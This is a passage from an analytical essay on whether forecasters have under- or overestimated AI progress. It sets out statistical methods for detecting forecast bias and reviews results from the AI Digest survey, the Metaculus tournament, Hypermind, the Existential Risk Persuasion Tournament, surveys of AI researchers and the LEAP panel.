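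5. Check where the outcomes fell in the forecast distributions.

The first step guards against the common mistake of testing forecasts for bias when they start to look biased. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) explains that an ordinary p-value is then invalid because the data determined the sample size. Running a 5% test on all the results so far after each of ten equal batches of questions raises the chance of a false alarm to about 19%.

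For waiting times, the ratio of the forecast wait to the actual wait matters because a two-year error is large for a short wait and small for a long one. If someone in 2025 forecast an event for 2030 and it came in 2028, the forecast wait was 1.67 times the actual wait. If they forecast 2050 and it came in 2048, the ratio is only 1.09. Averaging the natural logarithms of the ratios lets equal proportional errors in opposite directions cancel.

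When progress is faster than forecast, the error is negative for scores but positive for dates, so an analyst has to flip the sign of one kind before averaging them. From here on, a positive error always means that progress was faster than forecast.

Last, the analyst finds the percentile of each forecast distribution where the outcome landed and plots these percentiles as a histogram. Calibrated forecasts give a flat histogram. Biased forecasts pile outcomes up at one end, ranges that are too narrow pile them up at both ends, and ranges that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that when there are few questions, using very few bars can hide a problem, while using many can make even perfect forecasts look uneven. The word "conservative" can also cause confusion, because *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022),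 a guide to scoring software, uses "too conservative" to describe a forecaster whose ranges are too wide.

### Four benchmarks from the AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a public survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 that asked people to predict where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and they weren't typical of AI experts or of the public. According to Epoch AI, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Any bias in the survey's forecasts is bias among people who already expected fast progress. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely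 bad outcome, such as human extinction.

Four of the questions concerned benchmarks scored from 0% to 100%. The forecast in each row is the median of the respondents' own medians.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median forecast | Outcome | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
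| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |

The average error is +0.27, which is equivalent to forecasting 50% and getting 57%. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.68, so the standard error is 0.68/√4, or 0.34, and the average is only 0.8 standard errors from zero. With four observations, it would have to be 3.2 standard errors from zero to pass a 5% significance test. The 95% interval for the bias runs from −0.8 to +1.4. If forecasters had a bias of +0.27, and errors on different benchmarks were independent, an analyst would need about 50 benchmarks for an 80% chance of detecting it.

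The average error depends heavily on individual outcomes and on whose forecasts are used. When Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, the average error rose from +0.19 to +0.27. In February 2025, the forecasting website Metaculus showed forecasts on the same questions from a different group, in panels of 8 to 15 people: 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified, 70.3% for Cybench, 70.8% for OSWorld and 65.7% for FrontierMath. Their average error was negative, at −0.24, with a standard error of 0.38.

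AI Digest also asked about RE-Bench, seven open-ended machine-learning problems on which an AI system can score above 1 by beating a human expert's reference solution. The median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13. Calculating log-odds requires a maximum score, and the estimated ceilings on the seven tasks average 1.82. Dividing the forecast and outcome by that average and converting them to log-odds gives an error of +0.07. Adding RE-Bench as a fifth benchmark changes the average error to +0.23 and the standard error to 0.27, which is still far from establishing a bias. The RE-Bench outcome is also uncertain, because it comes from one model tested on five of the seven tasks, and newer models might have scored higher.

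### Bad starting points and a lucky median

On Cybench, respondents thought that AI developers would avoid reporting high scores that might look dangerous, and some expected the tasks to be hard and didn't extrapolate the trend. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the survey also gave respondents an outdated best score of 35%, because its organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents expected a gain of 1.11 in log-odds. The same gain from 45% would have produced a forecast of 71%, so the outdated score may account for about two fifths of the error.

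The median forecast on FrontierMath, 40%, was nearly perfect because errors in opposite directions offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24%, when the previous best had been 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who had already answered and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards, so a different mix of early and late answers would have made the combined median less accurate. The later group had also started from too high a number, because the question resolved on Epoch AI's own tests, in which o3 scored nearer 19%.

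An analyst who reports only the overall median for this question would wrongly credit forecasters with foresight, because that median includes answers given after the announcement. Publishing the date of every answer lets readers see this. AI Digest's organisers did much the same by splitting the results at the announcement.

### Revenue, risk levels and public concern

Apart from Cybench, respondents underestimated revenue the most. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much, or an error of +0.64 in natural logarithms. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the actual figure.

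About half of this error may again come from the starting point. The survey gave a figure of $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the real figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, and the outcome was 1.4 times that. Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with the year's total, but Epoch AI thinks this explains little of the error. Of the 33 who explained their reasoning, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and two clearly meant the year's total.

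Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risks from its own models in three areas. The median probability was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. If the outcomes were independent and the probabilities right, that would happen 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.65 × 0.3), so the result is weak evidence that respondents were biased towards expecting slow progress. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the weapons question because OpenAI had revised its rating system. If they had, the chance of the other two increases both happening would have been 39%, and there would have been almost no evidence of bias. They had to drop a fourth question, on persuasion, after OpenAI stopped rating that risk.

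The respondents erred in the opposite direction on public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. That error, −1.18 in log-odds, is the largest in the survey. Epoch AI suspects that people picked round numbers such as 1% or 2%.

The average across all seven numerical questions, +0.09, is meaningless as a measure of how well people forecast AI capabilities. It makes the group look almost unbiased because an overestimate of public worry cancelled an underestimate of revenue.

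About a third of respondents to each question also gave 80% ranges. Across the seven numerical questions, about 77% of those ranges contained the outcome. This is close to 80%, which suggests the ranges were about the right width. But if all the ranges were shifted half a standard deviation in the same direction, 75% would still contain the outcome, so the result can't rule out a bias of that size.

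### How pooling hid a bias in the Metaculus tournament

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives an example of biases that cancel. A chief forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One sets the centre half a standard deviation too high, another sets it half a standard deviation too low, and the third gets the centre right but makes the distribution 30% too wide. In a simulation of 10,000 forecasts, the combined histogram of where outcomes fell within the forecast distributions looked flat, because too many outcomes fell near the ends of the two biased students' distributions and too few near the ends of the third's.

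*On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts* (Bröcker, 2008) addresses the problem by sorting the forecasts into groups and checking each group. An analyst who grouped the forecasts by student would find the problem at once.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for the forecasters. The forecasts looked from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear outcomes. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), Prieto calculated where each outcome fell, as a percentile, in Metaculus's combined forecast at the time the question closed. He reversed the scale for questions on which a lower number meant faster progress. Across all 69 questions, the percentiles did not differ significantly from a flat distribution.

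Prieto then split the questions into the tournament's four categories. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. They had overestimated computing power, such as the performance of the best chips per dollar, and the number of research papers on particular topics. They had slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but by an amount that chance could explain. The differences between benchmarks and the other three categories were significant at the 1% level in one of his two tests, but in the other test the ranges for benchmarks and economic measures overlapped slightly.

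Forecasters therefore showed no overall bias across the full set of questions, but they predicted progress that was too slow in one part of it and too fast in another. The benchmark questions are the relevant ones for forecasting capabilities. Prieto doubts that some of the others measure AI progress at all. The questions about the world's largest supercomputers mostly concern machines that run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in a given six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

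Splitting forecasts into groups makes a false finding of bias more likely. If an analyst tests four unbiased groups at the 5% level, there is a 19% chance that at least one looks biased. Prieto's categories came from the design of the tournament, which makes them more credible than groups invented after seeing the errors.

A Metaculus employee asked Prieto how likely it was that the benchmark result was a statistical artefact, and whether he expected the same bias in comparable new questions. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but gave no number for new questions. He thought forecasters had probably learned from the experience, as he had, and that AI progress might also slow down, though he wouldn't bet on it. He considered the evidence of bias much weaker in the other categories, which had fewer questions. The biggest misses on computing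 came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, probably caused by pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners.

His 80% confidence is reasonable despite a p-value below 0.01, because the p-value assumes 69 independent draws and these weren't independent. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, so the results come from forecasters who hadn't yet seen the period of progress that later forecasts cover. An earlier analysis that Prieto cites, from July 2021, looked at 64 resolved AI questions and found weak evidence of the opposite bias, towards forecasting faster progress than occurred.

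### Questions that move together

A count of questions can mislead when one event affects many of them. If a single spike in chip prices makes ten forecasts wrong, the ten errors give an analyst evidence about only one event.

Forecast errors on different benchmarks are also correlated, because a better model usually raises the scores on all of them. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then n benchmarks carry about as much information about the average error as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four benchmarks are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones and thirty to 1.9, and the total stays below two however many are added.

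The usual standard error doesn't reveal this because it is based on how far the errors differ from each other, and a shared surprise moves them all together. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the correct standard error for the four AI Digest benchmarks would be 0.76 rather than 0.34. Nobody knows the real correlation, so the safest response is to collect forecasts from several years instead of adding more benchmarks from the same year.

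Outcomes can share measurement errors as well as causes. In Costa's audit of public evidence on AI progress, 52 of 71 quantitative measurements came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those 52 share tasks and methods, so if METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, every forecast scored against them will look too slow. Benchmarks can also change between the forecast and the outcome. An update to OSWorld in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, so respondents had predicted scores on a somewhat different test.

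### Memorable misses and unfinished questions

People rarely choose at random which forecasts to revisit. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at 50% success on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra judged that her forecast was already much too conservative. She was probably right about that forecast, but readers can't learn from this article alone about the forecasts she didn't revisit.

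Her record for 2025 looks quite different. She came third in the AI Digest survey. On Planned Obsolescence, she scored every answer and found that she had been too optimistic on nearly all the benchmarks and much too low on revenue, which she had forecast at about $17 billion. She thought she had made the opposite errors in earlier years, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating practical usefulness, but she had no written forecasts from those years to check.

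In August 2026, a run of AI results in mathematics prompted her to score her ten task forecasts for the year. In *Hurtling through 2026*, she found mathematics well ahead of her expectations, games somewhat ahead, and logistics and video about on track. Overall, she thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Scoring the full list showed a smaller gap between her forecasts and the results than mathematics alone would have. But the timing of the scoring still depended on a surprising success, and she notes that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

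Scoring in August creates another bias. Of the five easier tasks, AI had done two and probably a third, while the other two were still open. An event that someone predicts "by the end of the year" can happen in August, but it can't fail to happen until December. A score that counts only settled questions would therefore show three successes and no failures, and would make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look too cautious. (Counting failed predictions of human-level AI before it arrives has the opposite effect.)

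Waiting until every deadline in the set has passed avoids this problem. When that would take too long, the forecaster can state in advance a probability for each intermediate date, which makes an interim score fair. The Metaculus analysis lacked that protection. It scored the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023, and errors on the other 42, which were open or ambiguous, may differ. However, Prieto found that accuracy on the resolved questions didn't change with how far ahead the forecast looked.

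### When the most likely date isn't the median

The scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, up from 72%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* describes this progress as surprisingly slow, and it is fair to count the error against the scenario. But it would be wrong to compute its authors' bias from its later dates, including the 2027 in its title, because those weren't their median forecasts.

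A scenario usually follows a path that its authors consider especially likely, and for dates the most likely value tends to come before the median. For example, a lognormal forecast with a median of ten years and a 68% range of 4 to 25 years has a most likely value of 4.3 years, but the chance that the event has happened by then is only 18%. If a calibrated forecaster published only the most likely dates from such forecasts, those dates would be too early 82% of the time. An analyst who scored them as medians would wrongly conclude that the forecaster had a strong bias towards fast progress.

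When a source gives only a scenario, the analyst should look for the authors' percentiles and score those, or leave the dates out.

### Overconfidence among optimists and sceptics

Analysts can sometimes detect overconfidence before any question has resolved. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, to be answered with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the true value. One question was what share of human entrants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Respondents could give any range from 0% to 100%, but Carlini (2025) found that their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible outcome lay inside more than half of them, so at least half the respondents had to be wrong.

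If the errors are roughly normal, ranges that should contain 90% of outcomes but contain only half are too narrow by a factor of at least 2.4. Carlini also found that people gave ranges that were too narrow across his questions, both those who expected AI to put everyone out of work and those who thought it was a passing fad. Some of the sceptics' ranges were probably already wrong when they gave them. These sceptics placed the best system below the median contestant even in 2027, but Carlini thought an existing OpenAI model could already beat half the contestants in some contests.

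The AI Digest respondents did much better with their 80% ranges. Giving a range was optional, so the people who gave one may have been unusually careful, and they were forecasting only one year ahead. Carlini's result therefore doesn't provide a correction factor for other forecasts. It also doesn't show which way his respondents were biased on average, because that depends on outcomes that weren't known when he wrote.

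## What panels and surveys got wrong about the pace of progress

Since 2021, organised groups of forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance. Some groups did well in some years, though, and several of the worst misses were caused by the same few jumps in capabilities, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Forecasters predicted the best score AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The other two tested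 whether systems could recognise actions in videos and classify images altered to fool them.

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasts began. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. In log-odds, the gain was 2.61, nearly four times the 0.67 they expected. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%, which is 0.47 higher in log-odds. Both results fell in the far tails of the combined forecast. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than predicted, but accuracy on altered images improved somewhat more slowly.

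The miss on MATH looked worse because a language model called Minerva happened to set the record of 50.3% on the day the question resolved. Had the result come a day later, the forecast would have looked much better. But the forecasters had also predicted a score only a little above 50% for 2025, so Minerva had nearly reached their four-year forecast in the first year.

Hypermind also limited how wide a range people could give. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought a wider range might have included the actual MMLU result, but that his MATH forecast would probably still have missed. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to forecast MATH scores for 2026 without such a limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Scores had jumped like this before on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark,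 where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

Forecasters did better in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for June 2023. He slightly overestimated the MATH result (69.6%, at his 41st percentile) and slightly underestimated the MMLU result (at his 66th). Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had publicly warned them that their median of 72.5% looked wrong, because combining two existing techniques would already give about 74.2%.

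After the first year, he had assumed that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the forecasters. His evidence was partly anecdotal. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. By 2023 he had a higher opinion of the experts, and suggested that they forecast well when they have to write down numbers and have a little money at stake, but two benchmarks in one year are too little evidence to establish that.

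### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants went through four stages of discussion over four months and had incentives to forecast accurately and to make arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

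By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
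| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance of a result at least that good, a calibrated group's figures would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups averaged well below 50%, and the superforecasters' average was the lower of the two.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did in both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' in the first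 field and less accurate in the second.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. That overall result alone gave no reason to prefer the experts on AI, and their advantage on AI comes from four questions.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Using these results to justify "no change" as a default for AI benchmarks would repeat the mistake of pooling unlike questions. For example, the no-change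 rule would have wrongly predicted that AI still couldn't win gold at the olympiad.

The institute also found that correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were close to zero, so the tournament's results don't yet show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. More of its questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

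### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers have answered similar questions several times since 2016, so their forecasts can be compared with what happened. That year Katja Grace, founder of the research project AI Impacts, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading conferences and asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded the researchers' answers and judged them "just right" overall. By his count, their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. He counted their date of 2023 for AI that could write a high-school history essay as exactly right.

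His table also suggests that the researchers expected too much progress in the first few years and too little soon after, and that the two errors roughly cancelled in the total. Of the eleven milestones with median dates of 2023 or earlier, two arrived in the forecast year and none arrived sooner. The other nine were late or still hadn't arrived when he graded them, though one was only half a year late and the forecast year for another wasn't over. All six milestones that arrived early had a median date of 2026.

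Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly different people. This time Alexander found that nine milestones had come earlier than the median date and none later. The lack of late milestones means little, because the earliest median date in the new survey was 2024 and none could yet have been late. The early ones matter more, because eight of the nine came before the start of the researchers' 90% ranges.

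AI had already met three of the nine milestones when the researchers answered. In 2019 an AI system beat elite poker players, including a winner of the World Series of Poker, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027. Perhaps some respondents assumed that these questions meant something harder than what AI had already done. But ChatGPT, released three months after the survey ended, met five other milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away. The order in which they expected AI to meet the milestones was also almost unrelated to the order in which it met them.

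Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for a task that seems hard but possible, whatever year it is. In the six years between the two surveys, the median date moved about three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. If AI reaches a milestone in 2023, people who answer "in six years" both times will be off by one year in 2016 and by five years in 2022.

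The answers also depended heavily on the wording. In 2016 the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but the median for machines that do the same in every occupation was 2138. When 2,778 researchers answered a new round in October 2023, the date for outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in 2022 and the date for full automation of all occupations was 48 years earlier, but the two were still decades apart. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. That would make the dates too early, so it can't explain forecasts that were too late.

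The largest miss so far came from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. The forecast wait of more than 29 years was roughly 17 times the actual wait of less than two.

Researchers had underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics before. In 2016 their median forecast for when AI would prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. Some people overestimated the pace. One prediction collected in *2025 in AI predictions* gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, which was wrong by less than a year.

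### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP's design removes some of these problems. Its researchers invite named experts, pay them $2,000 a year, show them recent data and offer prizes for accuracy. By late 2025 the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Leading AI companies employed 18% of the experts invited but only 8% of those who answered. Experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. But when Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, the main results hardly changed, so an unbalanced sample is unlikely to explain the panel's low forecasts.

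| Question | Asked | Median expert | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by end of 2030 | Summer 2025 | 75% | 50% on the original problems, 94% on the corrected ones, both in 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by end of 2030 | 2025 | 20% chance | Solution published September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by end of 2026 | Late 2025 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
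| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by end of 2030 | Late 2025 | 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Time horizon at 80% success by end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours before the survey closed |

The experts expected AI's score on FrontierMath to rise from 19% to 75% in about five and a half years. AI reached 50% on the original problems with more than four years to go, which was 57% of the expected gain in log-odds. The median member of the public had expected AI to reach 50% by the end of 2030.

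Both mathematics questions could still resolve in a way that hides how low the forecasts were. If about three in five of the faulty FrontierMath problems mark right answers as wrong, no system can exceed 75% on the uncorrected version that LEAP uses, and the experts' forecast may be scored as correct or even too high. The other question resolves as "No" without reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. Todd expects that validating the September solution could take several years. LEAP also asked for a probability for the end of 2027, and if validation runs past that date, forecasters who said AI wouldn't solve a prize problem by then will get a good score.

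In November and December 2025, experts predicted how well AI would score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming-contest problems. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score they expected for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

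A reader's comment there gives a reason for caution about the size of the miss. The relevant set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. Earlier models had each solved just one, but together they had solved three, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the collective total. The 95% interval for a score of five out of 15 runs from about 12% to 62%, which includes the experts' forecast of 14% for 2026. But Todd reports that the best score was 53% by the end of 2025, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

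### Time horizons in spring 2026

LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The best time horizon at 80% success was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already within the range of the expert and superforecaster medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

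AI had passed the public's median forecast before the survey ended. The experts had not yet been proved wrong, but in under three weeks AI had made about 89% of the gain they expected for the rest of the year, measured on a log scale. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling time of about seven months. Todd predicted six hours, which implies doubling about every four months, and said in October that his forecast was on track.

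One measurement is a weak basis for judging a trend, especially because METR's estimates have wide margins of error. The record is also the highest of many noisy estimates, so it tends to be somewhat too high. But the question was about the record, so forecasters should have allowed for this bias.

### The scenario question

Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked LEAP panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the probabilities experts gave the scenarios themselves, and commentators often quote them to support claims they can't support.

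Suppose one expert is certain that the world will fit the moderate scenario but expects 28% of the panel to call progress slow. Another sees a 28% chance that everyone on the panel will call it slow and a 72% chance that nobody will. Both answer 28%, though the first gives the slow scenario no chance. The average answer is therefore a forecast of the share of the panel that will call progress slow, and it doesn't show that the panel saw a 72% chance that progress would not be slow.

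Critics raised this online soon after the release. A co-author of the study at first defended describing the answers as probabilities, arguing that a crowd's later judgement can stand in for the truth. The institute later changed the wording to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" progress was rapid.

The same critics objected that the slow scenario isn't very slow. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected less than this still had to divide 100% among the three options. The author replied that people were to choose the *best* match, so the slow option also covered worlds with less progress, and that some panellists believed AI had already reached it. If panellists disagree this much about what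 AI can do now, they may also disagree in 2030 about which scenario fits best. The result would then depend as much on their standards as on AI's progress, so the benchmark questions are better evidence of bias.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts by group. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Three of Todd's own forecasts fell inside the stated ranges, and two were much too slow.

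The scorecard covers questions that Todd chose, in a year when AI made dramatic progress in mathematics. It also came before many of the deadlines, so forecasts for the end of 2026 that were too high couldn't yet be proven wrong. Todd's own median for the AI companies' revenue, $225 billion a year by December, may turn out to be too high.

One of the smaller misses may be due to a starting figure that was too low. Todd says that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. If this is LEAP's question on working hours, as it seems to be, the panellists had seen a starting figure of 2%, so they expected the share to double. A later version of the study behind that figure put the share for late 2024 at about 4.1%. From that starting point, the share grew by only about 40%, so the panel overestimated growth even though its forecast was too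 low.

In LEAP's early surveys, experts expected more AI progress than the public did. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts. The public predicted less progress than experts on 71% of them, more on 21%, and about the same on the rest. Superforecasters predicted slightly less progress than experts.

By spring 2026 this order had partly reversed. The median superforecaster expected AI to reliably complete eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than the median expert did. The institute had also asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On the scale it used, 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Trusting experts over superforecasters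 on AI would therefore have been sound in 2022 but doubtful by 2026.

Superforecasters also expected AI to overtake them sooner than the other groups did. ForecastBench compares how well AI systems and people forecast. In LEAP's February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on the benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Many added that the benchmark made an early win easier because AI systems get several attempts to beat a fixed human score from 2024.

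Even that date may be too late. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. A separate contest on Metaculus, which doesn't rely on the frozen human score, had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters still beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Neither result shows AI beating the human forecasters, so the forecast of 2028 remains open.

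### Caution, error or a shared surprise

Panels could have underestimated the pace of progress for three different reasons. Their members may have deliberately given cautious forecasts, they may have held the same mistaken view of AI year after year, or one unexpected advance may have made many reasonable forecasts wrong at once.

The forecasts show little sign of deliberate caution. Hypermind, the tournament and LEAP all rewarded accuracy, which discouraged forecasters from shading their answers, though it didn't remove every reason to do so. Tournament participants who wanted to avoid hype about technology would hardly have expected carbon capture to reach 32 to 60 times its actual level. Caution also doesn't explain why researchers dated a poker victory eight years after it happened. They either didn't know about the result or didn't think the question through.

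A similar example comes from the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, when superforecasters gave a 95th percentile of 55% for the best MATH score in 2024, even though Minerva scored 50.3% at about that time. Steinhardt thought they had overlooked Minerva's result. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later stage, once they had more time and could read what others had found.

A panel's organisers could easily run a direct test for caution by telling a random half of its members that nobody would publish their answers, even anonymously or as part of a median. If that half predicted faster progress, the difference would measure how much caution had slowed the other half's forecasts. LEAP's participants have also written 1.7 million words of reasons for their forecasts, which analysts could search for margins of caution added on purpose.

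It is harder to tell a lasting error from a single surprise that affected several forecasts. If the tournament's four AI outcomes were independent and the superforecasters were calibrated, an average probability as low as 9.7% would come up about once in a thousand tries. If all four outcomes moved together because better language models raised them all, it would come up about one time in ten. For the experts' average of 24.6%, the chances are 4% and 25%. The second case is probably closer to the truth, since MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models. Similarly, five of the nine early milestones in the 2022 survey of researchers arrived with a single product.

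Forecasters can take a surprise into account, so it shouldn't throw off their new forecasts as it did their old ones. Sometimes they did adjust, as when Steinhardt and Metaculus were about right in the year after Minerva. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that OpenAI's o3 passed the AI Digest respondents' early FrontierMath forecasts a year ahead of time. After that, later respondents and the small Metaculus group forecast too high.

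But LEAP's experts had seen Minerva, ChatGPT, o3 and the olympiad gold when they forecast LiveCodeBench Pro scores in late 2025, and AI almost immediately reached the score they had predicted for five years out. A few months later they forecast time horizons, and AI came close to overtaking that forecast just as quickly. Repeated surprises in the same direction start to look like an error in people's expectations. Persistent error is the better explanation for the AI researchers, whose predicted dates kept moving later while AI met the milestones. The evidence is more evenly balanced for the superforecasters, because they have since revised their views more than anyone else.

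LEAP can settle much of this because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Forecasts made just after each major advance can be compared with the results a year later. If those forecasts are too high about as often as too low, the earlier misses were mostly surprises, but if they are too low every time, the panel has a lasting bias. One year's benchmarks may amount to little more than one observation, so the answer will take time. Even an unbiased panel would forecast too low five years in a row about 3% of the time.

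## Where forecasts of AI ran too fast

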